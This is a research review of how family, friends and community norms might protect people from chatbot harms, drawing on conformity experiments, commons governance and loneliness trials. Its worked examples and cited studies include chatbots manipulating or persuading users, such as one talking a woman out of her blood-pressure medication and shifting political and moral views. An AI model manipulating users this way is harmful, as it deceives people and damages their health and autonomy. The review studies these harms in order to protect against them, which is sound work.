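# Community norms and mutual support as protection against harms from AI: how they work and what the evidence shows

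## What counts as a community safeguard, and which harms is it meant to prevent?

Community safeguards against harms from AI are the shared rules, habits and relationships through which people protect one another when they use AI systems, or when someone else uses such systems on them. Examples include a family that agrees on a secret word to expose a cloned voice on the telephone, and a circle of friends who would notice if one of them stopped coming out in the evenings. They differ from the laws that states enforce and the technical controls that AI companies build into their products. For most of these safeguards, research on whether they work is still at an early stage.

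Much of the interest in community safeguards comes from the spread of chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and their parents, for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on other people, because they can respond only to what they know about.

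### Norms, practices, communities and mutual support

A *norm* is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. For example, a group of friends may not paste one another's private messages into a chatbot, and would be annoyed with anyone who did. A habit doesn't depend on such expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. A student who leaves her phone in the kitchen overnight because she sleeps better also has a habit. She is following a norm if she does it because everyone else in the house does and would comment on a lapse, and she may well stop when she moves out.

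People enforce norms through informal sanctions. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, lists praise, status and reputation as rewards, and shaming, ridicule and ostracism as punishments. No official administers these, and often nobody has written the rule down, which makes a norm easy to maintain but hard to change on purpose. People can also misjudge what others expect. In one study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. In the same way, teenagers could each prefer not to answer messages at midnight while believing that their friends expect them to. Harmful and widely disliked norms can last a long time, so a norm's survival does not prove that it does any good.

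A *community practice* is something a group does regularly, such as checking a claim together. It can be started, stopped and studied. For example, a book club might spend ten minutes of each meeting checking a video or message that a member suspects is AI-made. A practice can exist without a norm, because the group may not think less of members who skip those ten minutes.

In a *close-knit community*, the members know one another, meet repeatedly and can reward or sanction one another informally. For example, members of a village choir might hear within a week that one of the tenors has been taking investment tips from a chatbot, and they can raise it at rehearsal. An online forum with 50,000 members may have detailed rules and active moderators without being close-knit. One hypothesis in the literature on norms is that cooperative rules tend to arise in close-knit communities, and that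 these rules tend to be simple because people find delayed or disproportionate punishment hard to understand. If that is right, "no phones upstairs" is more likely to become a norm than a timetable of permitted uses.

*Mutual support* is help exchanged among people in a similar position, without a professional in charge. For example, people trying to cut down on a companion chatbot (a conversational AI system used for company, emotional support or romance) might agree to call one another on bad evenings. A group led by a therapist does not meet this definition.

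### Why the same chatbot can have different effects

All four ideas assume that AI harms are *sociotechnical*, meaning that they depend on both the system and the social arrangements around its use. The same model, with the same settings, may affect a teenager who discusses its answers with her sister differently from one who talks only to the model.

There is a sociological reason to expect this. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, 2026) applies power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of something they value when they have fewer alternatives. For someone who values company, dependence on a chatbot should therefore grow as the number of available friends shrinks. On this account, dependence is a matter of degree and becomes harmful when users find it hard to stop using the chatbot despite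 being hurt. The argument is theoretical. Its support comes from earlier studies of users of the companion app Replika, some of whom valued the app most when they had no human to rely on. Nobody has yet measured how few alternatives is too few.

Survey evidence is consistent with this but does not settle the matter. *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, by the Jed Foundation, an American youth mental health charity, found that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI was used in place of care than when it was part of wider support. But young people who lack care probably differ from those who have it in many other ways. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) summarises more than a year of interviews by the research institute Data & Society. The researchers repeatedly heard that users turn to general-purpose chatbots when they are alone, often at emotionally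 vulnerable moments. Being alone is therefore one of the conditions in which people use chatbots, and testing the software by itself would miss it.

### Four ways to regulate a teenager's nights

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig devised the best-known scheme for comparing different kinds of safeguards. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), which builds on *The New Chicago School* (Lessig, 1998), argues that four things regulate behaviour: law, norms, the market and architecture. Law works through the threat of punishment by the state, norms through the threat of punishment by a community, and markets through price. Architecture is the built or natural world as people find it, such as walls and highways. Its counterpart on a computer network is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do.

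A boy in a documentary quoted by Screenagers' *Chatbots Are in Our Kids’ Beds (Literally)* says he goes to ChatGPT at two in the morning because it will always let him vent. It is uncertain how many teenagers do the same. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) analysed device logs from 6,488 children and teenagers between September 2024 and April 2025. Among those aged 15 to 17, 22.2% had used a generative AI app between 10 pm and 4 am at least once in the seven months, and 14.9% had spent at least three minutes on one at night. Night was the least common time of day for use in every age group. The logs came from families who had installed a parental monitoring app, so teenagers without such oversight may behave differently. The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on these apps, while the heaviest user spent nearly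 three hours. These findings suggest that some teenagers do use chatbots as the boy describes, but that they are a minority.

Each of Lessig's four modes would reach this teenager by a different route:

- **Law.** A statute could oblige companies to restrict long late-night sessions with minors, and a regulator could fine those that do not.
- **Market.** The company could charge by the hour. Under a flat subscription, or a free service, the third hour of the night costs her nothing.
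- **Architecture.** The app could lock at eleven, or the only charger in the house could be in the kitchen.
- **Norms.** Her family could agree that nobody takes a phone to bed, and her friends' families could agree on the same thing. Screenagers recommends both keeping devices out of bedrooms and teaming up with other parents. The second step matters because a rule that only one household follows is open to the reply that everyone else is allowed.

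The modes also differ in timing. Lessig pointed out that architecture constrains people as they act, whereas law and norms punish them afterwards, although people may internalize a norm and obey it unprompted. This delay is a serious weakness of norms for the fifteen-year-old, because the conversation took place at two in the morning and nobody could disapprove until they found out, if they ever did. A locked app can block the conversation even when everyone else is asleep.

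Community safeguards belong mainly under norms, but they don't fit there perfectly, for two reasons. First, groups also use the other modes. When a family has a norm of keeping the charger in the kitchen, it is using architecture. Law can also work through the other modes. In Lessig's example, a government that wants less smoking can use all four: it can ban smoking, tax it, pay for advertisements that change what people think of it, or limit the nicotine in cigarettes. Second, mutual support hardly constrains anybody. A friend who is willing to take a call at midnight provides an alternative, and in power-dependence theory, alternatives reduce dependence.

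Lessig thought that norms might be the best regulator in a small, closely knit community, and that code would be the most effective one on computer networks. A teenager's chatbot use happens in both settings at once, so his scheme does not predict which would work better. *Regulation by Software* (2005) objects to treating code as a kind of architecture. It argues that software is a mode of regulation in its own right, because it applies rules rigidly, can be opaque, cannot be ignored and may fail suddenly. A parent can tell an ordinary night from a night of crisis, but a bedtime lock would shut out the fifteen-year-old on both.

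### The three harms and their neighbours

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, whereas persuasion by argument works by giving them reasons. If the fifteen-year-old is thinking of leaving the drama club, a chatbot reply that sets out what she would gain and lose is an attempt at persuasion. A reply that invents a statistic about school clubs or plays on her fear of being disliked is manipulation, even if leaving is the right decision. A rough test is whether the reply would still influence her if she knew exactly how it worked. Experiments that record people's opinions before and after a conversation detect both kinds of influence, so a large shift in opinion is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

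*Isolation* means having little contact with other people, and *loneliness* is the felt lack of connection. An observer could measure isolation by counting meetings and calls, but only the person who feels lonely can report it. Either can occur without the other. A pupil surrounded by classmates all day may be lonely, for example. The difference matters especially for chatbots, because an evening's conversation with one could ease loneliness while leaving isolation unchanged or making it worse. Reports do not always distinguish the two. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* says pupils who turned to chatbots for emotional support or personal advice were more likely to "feel isolated", which is loneliness as defined here.

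*Value drift* is a gradual change in what a person or group cares about that they did not choose and would not endorse on reflection. For example, a teenager might talk every night for a year with a chatbot that nearly always agrees with her, and come to treat any disagreement from friends as disrespect. She never decided to think this way, and at the start of the year she would have been dismayed to learn that she would. A considered change of mind can be just as large without being drift, as when someone gives up meat after months of reading and argument and can explain why.

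Value drift is the hardest of the three to establish. The test depends on what a person would endorse on reflection, but her values may already have changed by the time she reflects. Researchers can compare her present views with commitments she stated earlier, or ask whether she still approves once she sees how the change came about. Neither method is conclusive, since people also outgrow earlier commitments for good reasons.

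### How to read the evidence

Testimony, such as the boy's account of two in the morning, can show that something happens and suggest why, but not how often it happens or what would have happened otherwise.

A cross-sectional survey collects answers from many people at one point in time. It can measure how common a behaviour is and what it is associated with, but not which came first. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a Jed Foundation survey of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17, in which those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Kayla Anderson, the psychologist who leads the foundation's research, cautioned that the data do not show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. A larger sample makes percentages more precise but does not show the direction of cause,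 so the Ontario study, with 39,761 respondents, has the same limitation.

Longitudinal surveys return to the same people over months or years. Anne Maheux, the developmental psychologist who led the study of device logs, told the same reporter about a forthcoming study of middle schoolers in one state, in which pupils who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. This suggests that the chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness, which a single survey can't show. But a common cause, such as a family breaking up, could still drive a child to the chatbot and later deepen the loneliness.

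A natural experiment uses a change that the people under study did not choose. Suppose one school district bans phones overnight on residential trips and its neighbour does not. Late-night chatbot use on those trips falls from 30% of pupils to 20% in the first district, and from 30% to 26% in the second. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in groups that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in groups that did not. Here, the estimated effect of the ban is a reduction of six percentage points, which is the ten-point fall in the first district minus the four-point fall in the second. This estimate is valid only if use would have changed by the same amount in both districts without the ban.

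In a randomised trial, researchers assign the safeguard at random, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. This is the strongest design for showing cause, but it suits some safeguards better than others. Researchers can offer a random half of a waiting list places in a weekly support group, but they cannot assign people ten-year friendships. To test a norm, they have to randomise whole schools or clubs, because a norm is shared by a group.

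Random assignment matters so much here because friends choose each other. Suppose 200 teenagers answer a survey, of whom 100 began the year in good mental health and 100 began it anxious. Suppose also that friends have no effect on how anyone fares, but that healthy teenagers find it easier to keep friends.

| | Several close friends | Few friends |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy at the start | 8 of 80 distressed a year later (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
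| Anxious at the start | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find that teenagers with few friends were two and a half times as likely to be distressed as those with several. If 10% of the healthy teenagers and 50% of the anxious ones also use a chatbot every night, regardless of how many friends they have, then nightly use is 18% among those with several friends and 42% among those with few. The survey would seem to show that friends reduce both chatbot use and distress, although the example assumes they affect neither. The differences disappear when healthy and anxious teenagers are compared separately, but this requires knowing who was anxious at the start.

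Selection can also hide a benefit. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health as among those who had not. This is probably because distressed people are more likely to seek both kinds of help, rather than because physicians send patients to chatbots. For the same reason, a support group that attracts the most troubled users could look harmful in a survey even while it was helping them.

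## How could other people protect someone from an AI system's influence?

Suppose a chatbot has persuaded a woman that she can safely stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. Other people could protect her in at least six ways. Her brother could give her a second opinion, or he could simply disagree with the chatbot out loud, which might make it easier for her to disagree too. Her family could have a habit of waiting a few days before any decision about medicine. A friend could notice that she has changed. Her friends could also give her the company she would otherwise seek from the chatbot. A group she belongs to could have a rule about medical advice from chatbots and enforce it by disapproving when members break it. These mechanisms fail under different conditions, and much of the evidence for them comes from experiments and fieldwork that did not involve chatbots.

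### An independent second opinion

A second opinion helps because two people who judge separately are less likely to make the same mistake. How much it helps depends on how independent their judgments are and whether the first person asks for a second opinion at all. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose a chatbot convinces any one person of a certain false claim with probability 0.3, and people act on what they believe. If a user acts only when a second person independently agrees, the chatbot has to convince both of them, and the risk that the user acts on the claim falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If half of the people asked for a second opinion consult the same chatbot and then always agree with the user, the chance of agreement rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the risk to 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. If everyone asked judges independently, but only 40% of convinced users ask anyone,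 the other 60% act on the claim unchecked, and the risk is 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.216.

| Arrangement (illustration) | Risk of acting on the false claim |
|---|---|
| The user decides alone | 0.300 |
| One independent person must agree | 0.090 |
| Half of second persons ask the same chatbot and always agree | 0.195 |
| Only 40% of convinced users ask anyone | 0.216 |
| Only 40% ask, but two independent people must agree | 0.191 |
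| 80% ask, and one independent person must agree | 0.132 |

Whether users ask their friends, and whether those friends are independent of the chatbot, matters more than how many friends they have. If only 40% of convinced users ask, the risk cannot fall below 0.18, however many friends each of them has. If 80% ask, the risk falls to 0.132 with just one friend each. If there is an even chance that a user's whole circle of friends relies on the same chatbot, the risk stays above 0.15 however large the circle is, while one independent friend lowers it to 0.09. It is plausible that only 40% would ask, given how few of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey had told anyone about the mental health advice they got from chatbots.

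Asking a different chatbot provides only a limited check on the first, because models from different companies tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

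It is less clear how far these shared errors spread to people. Spiro detected no shift towards the models' errors among forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared. However, these forecasters were more accurate than the models, and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

People can also come to judge less independently without any AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting tournament in which teammates could see one another's forecasts. Teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors, which suggests that the teammates' shared errors came from seeing one another's forecasts. The woman's brother would therefore do best to form his own view about the tablets before she tells him what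 the chatbot said.

Agreement can be less reassuring than it feels. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. They also calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. If a large circle of friends never disagrees about anything difficult, they may all be getting their answers from the same source.

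Even a good second opinion can lead people to reject correct advice from an AI system. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI model. When a second opinion always appeared next to the model's answer, people followed the model less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. It made little difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

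In the third experiment, participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only where the second opinions usually agreed with the model. This comparison is weaker than the others because participants decided whether to ask.

### A dissenter who makes disagreement easier

The woman may already have doubts about stopping her tablets and need only one other person to voice them. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic evidence for this, a series of experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Seven to nine male students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who match such lines on their own make mistakes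 less than 1% of the time. The 123 students tested in this way agreed with the majority on 36.8% of the trials where it was wrong, although about a quarter of them never did.

Asch then gave the student an ally who answered truthfully, and errors fell to a quarter of their level under a unanimous majority. Dissenters who answered wrongly also helped. Errors fell to 9% when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. When the dissenter's line was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by only about a third. Much of the benefit therefore came from breaking the unanimity. Most students felt warmly towards the ally but denied that he had made them independent, so people may be poor judges of how much their friends protect them.

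An ally who changes sides is little help. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the student's errors rose to about the level seen without an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. If the woman's brother backs her doubts for a week and then starts agreeing with the chatbot, she may be no better protected than if he had never spoken.

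These results may not carry over to chatbots, for two reasons. First, conformity varies with time and place, since Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* cites a British replication from 1980 that found almost none. Second, people usually face one chatbot at a time, and Asch's students erred in only 3.6% of trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, with larger majorities adding little. But his opponents gave no reasons, and a chatbot can argue at length. The ally result probably applies best when someone faces several sources that agree, such as a group chat in which everyone quotes the same model.

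Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested something close to this with 348 participants in Japan. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. They switched answers 84% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them, but switched to the majority's answer only 44% of the time when one of the three disagreed with the other two.

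That made them more likely to keep a correct answer when the majority was wrong (60% of the time, up from 21%), but less likely to accept correction when the majority was right (46%, down from 90%). The disagreements arose naturally and were not randomly assigned, so the split cases may also have been harder. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and some participants found such disagreement confusing. A dissenter weakens the majority's influence whether or not the majority is right, so the woman's brother needs to know something about blood pressure as well as be willing to object.

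A companion who is also persuaded may offer no protection against an AI system's influence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second AI agent joined the conversation as a fellow target of persuasion. People changed their attitudes more when this agent was persuaded than when it resisted. If an AI system shifts a whole group at once, people who could have dissented might therefore add to the pressure instead.

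### Delay before acting

A delay gives strong feelings time to fade. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money, often out of anger. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but around 65–75% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

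The effect is not universal. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* tested a 24-hour wait in a large internet experiment. The wait reduced rejections when the stakes were lottery tickets with several large prizes, but not when they were ordinary amounts of cash.

In both experiments, players who waited also became more willing to accept a bad deal, so waiting does not always favour the cautious choice. A day's wait could help the woman if a chatbot's reply makes her panic, but it could also weaken a healthy first reaction of alarm at being told to stop her tablets.

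Delay protects people much less once an AI system has changed what they believe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a chatbot tried to persuade British adults on political issues, and 36–42% of the immediate effect on their views remained a month later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgements were still present after two weeks, in a small experiment with about 50 participants.

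Persuasion fades eventually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an average effect of 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. Few families could make a rule of waiting that long. A delay of a few days helps against a false belief mainly by giving the person time to ask someone else, and it helps little if they spend those days asking the chatbot for reassurance.

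### Someone who notices a change

The mechanisms so far mostly rely on the person at risk to do something, such as ask for advice or agree to wait, but she may not see any need to. In Asch's experiments, all the students who yielded to the majority underestimated how often they had done so. If people misjudge their own conformity over a few minutes of comparing lines, they may well miss a gradual change over months of conversations with an AI system.

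A friend could notice a change in someone that she misses herself, but he must have known her before it, see her often enough to compare, and be willing to say something. He must also have changed little himself, because a friend who has changed in the same way has lost his point of comparison. Even then, he can't tell the cause just from noticing the change. If she has stopped coming to dinner, she might be absorbed in a chatbot, depressed or simply busy at work.

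The evidence that friends can protect someone from an AI's influence is indirect. Asch's result shows that people can be unaware of influence, but it doesn't show that their friends would notice it or that a friend's remark would help. Accusing someone might just teach them to hide their conversations with the AI, while asking how they have been gives them a chance to mention those conversations.

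### Human company that meets the same need

Spending time with other people could protect the woman even if none of them knew she used a chatbot. Power-dependence theory predicts that people depend less on a source of something they value when they can also get it elsewhere. If she talks to the chatbot mainly because her evenings are empty, a weekly card game and visits from a neighbour could reduce both the time she spends with it and the weight she gives its advice.

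Spending time with other people reduces someone's reliance on a chatbot only if it meets the need that the chatbot was meeting. A card game on Thursday won't help her when she is frightened at two in the morning, and relatives won't help much if she wants to say embarrassing things without being judged. She might enjoy the card game and still ask the chatbot about her medication. The number of friends she has is therefore a poor predictor of whether she will turn to a chatbot.

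### Informal sanctions that make a shared rule stick

A rule such as "nobody changes their medicine on a chatbot's advice" is easier to keep when others keep it too. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson (1986) studied how neighbours enforce such rules in Shasta County, a cattle-ranching area of northern California. He found that although an owner's legal liability for stray cattle depended on whether the land was officially "open" or "closed" range, residents largely ignored the distinction. Nearly all of them thought owners should control their animals everywhere, and in most years nobody in the county sued over damage by stray livestock.

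Enforcement started gently. A neighbour who found a stray cow would telephone the owner, who was expected to apologise and fetch it. People put up with small losses but kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One resident, Larry Brennan, lost hay worth $300 to $500 to another man's cattle and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the other man in his debt. If an owner kept offending, neighbours gossiped about him. After that they might drive his cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them, and a few did shoot them. Complaints to officials and claims for money came later still.

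Ellickson attributed this order to the many ties between neighbours. They dealt with one another over water, fences, social events and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years. A bad reputation in one of these areas could hurt them in the others. Someone whose only tie to a group is a monthly video call has much less to lose from a bad reputation there.

The system broke down with Frank Ellis, the rancher whose cattle had eaten Brennan's hay. Ellis did not care what his neighbours thought of him. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would care what other large ranchers thought, but he did not. One neighbour eventually took him to court and settled for $300 in damages and $100 towards legal fees. An AI company is in a similar position to Ellis because it has no standing in the neighbourhood to lose. Gossip can influence the people who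 use a chatbot, but it seldom affects the company that designs it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations with others that had failed. She identified eight "design principles" that long-lasting rules have in common, which she restates in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009). Two of the principles concern enforcement.

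- **Monitoring.** The people who check for breaches are users themselves, or answer at least partly to the users. Many people will follow a costly rule as long as they believe that most others are following it, and monitors give them grounds for that belief.
- **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and context of the offence. The first one is often too small to cancel out the gain from cheating. Ostrom argues that it works mainly as information: the offender learns that others have noticed, and everyone else learns that breaches do not pass unseen. It also allows for honest mistakes.

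In a family with a rule against phones in bedrooms, a teenager who breaks it once might get a remark at breakfast, and would have to hand the phone over at night only after breaking it repeatedly. Ostrom's principles also suggest that the teenagers should have a say in the rule. A parent who announces a bedtime ban is a powerful insider, and according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work, people are more likely to break rules that powerful insiders dictate or that come from outside.

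The evidence for the principles is fairly broad, although it concerns natural resources. Ostrom describes a review of 33 studies by her student Michael Cox, in which 73% were moderately or highly supportive and only one was strongly negative. She also cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which found that local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and that forests were in better condition where they did. These are comparisons between places rather than experiments, so communities that monitor well may also differ in other ways.

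Chatbot use is harder to monitor than cattle or forests because neighbours can't see a conversation on someone's phone. The group often has to rely on people to report themselves, and harsh penalties discourage that. In the illustration above, 40% of convinced users asked an independent person, and the risk was 0.216. If fear of a scolding cut that share to 20%, the risk would rise to 0.258, and the rule would have to prevent enough bad decisions in other ways to offset the increase.

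## Do human relationships reduce loneliness and dependence among chatbot users?

Much of the research on chatbots and loneliness contrasts two hypotheses. The *displacement* hypothesis is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. The *compensation* hypothesis is that a chatbot makes up for missing human contact.

The finding that lonely people use chatbots more fits both displacement and compensation, but the two predict different outcomes. Suppose a widower with few friends starts talking to a chatbot for an hour every evening. Displacement predicts that he will see fewer people than before and, in time, feel lonelier. Compensation predicts that he will feel better than a similar widower without a chatbot, and that he will benefit more from it than a neighbour with plenty of company would. Both effects could occur in the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness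 among higher vocational college students* (2026) proposes that a chatbot's support may comfort lonely students while making them more anxious about talking to people, which could add to their loneliness later.

Researchers who study human relationships also ask two questions. Some give people someone new to talk to and measure what changes. Others compare people who already have many friends with people who have few. Such comparisons are weaker evidence, as the earlier example of the 200 teenagers showed. They are also of little use to the widower, who needs to know whether finding a friend now would help.

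### Starting to talk to another person

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports the most direct test of new human contact, a trial with 296 first-semester university students. The trial was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. Li and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026.

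The researchers assigned each student at random to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student, chosen at random. A second group texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers included the journal group to measure the effect of a small daily routine without a conversation partner. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the team designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

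404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% over two weeks among students who texted a peer, compared with about 2% in both the group that texted Sam and the group that kept a journal. The fall in the peer group was modest, but the intervention was very cheap.

Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal, but their loneliness was no lower two weeks later.

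In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, an interview with Hepburn, Li described an analysis of about 2,000 daily conversations in which a GPT model rated each side's empathy. The model rated Sam considerably more empathetic than the human partners, so a lack of warmth does not explain Sam's failure. However, the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it. The trial did not vary this, so it remains a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. About a third of the peer group exchanged contact details.

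The peer condition is close to mutual support as defined earlier, but it was not a support group for people whom chatbots had already harmed. The evidence on those groups is separate.

The trial has several limitations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the students in the peer group met briefly face to face before they began texting. Some of the benefit may have come from that meeting, so strangers who only text might gain less. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The researchers also chose these students because they had just started university, not because they relied on chatbots. Someone who already spends every evening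 with a companion chatbot might find it harder to start texting a stranger, or enjoy it less.

The trial supports neither hypothesis. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping a one-sentence journal, which counts against compensation, at least for students who are only mildly lonely. Displacement predicts that the students who talked to Sam would become lonelier, and they did not, though two weeks may be too short for the effect to appear.

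### What a chatbot does for loneliness on its own

Other experiments had more favourable results for chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a set by De Freitas's own team. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. It recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next.

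That last detail helps reconcile these results with Li's. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely for an hour every night without changing how lonely she generally is. A questionnaire given right after the conversation would detect the relief, but one about her life in general might not.

De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students who received nothing. This is better evidence for compensation because the benefit lasted longer than a single conversation. But the comparison group was given no daily activity, so the benefit could partly reflect a regular routine or the attention that came with taking part. Li included a journal group to rule out that explanation.

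In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. A trial of this size would probably miss any effect much smaller than half a standard deviation, so it rules out a large harm or benefit, but not a small one.

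The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a wish to connect with other people, which would mean the chatbot did not reduce the users' desire for human company. It could also mean that the chatbot increased a need it did not satisfy.

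The largest experiment offers some evidence that chatbot use displaces human contact, but that evidence does not come from its randomised comparisons. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the season.

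In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial loneliness and socialising. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so a common cause, such as a failing marriage, could explain both the longer conversations and the loneliness. The researchers did randomise some features, including whether people used voice or text. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they report some advantages for voice, which faded with heavy use. In another version of the abstract, they report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so those advantages are not a sound basis for advice.

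### A year on Character.AI

Displacement may take longer than a few weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. They measured engagement by how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they disclosed personal matters.

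The researchers then estimated a chain of associations. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later. Those who were more engaged a year later spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The coefficients below are in standard deviations. The indirect path is the product of the second and third columns of figures.

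| Type of engagement | Start → one year later | Engagement → time with people | Time with people → well-being | Indirect path | Remaining direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | 0.42 | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant and follow the pattern displacement predicts, but they are very small. For intensity of use, the effect is −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore score about 0.03 points lower on a seven-point well-being scale as a result of spending less time with people. Few people would notice a difference that small in themselves, but it could still matter across millions of users.

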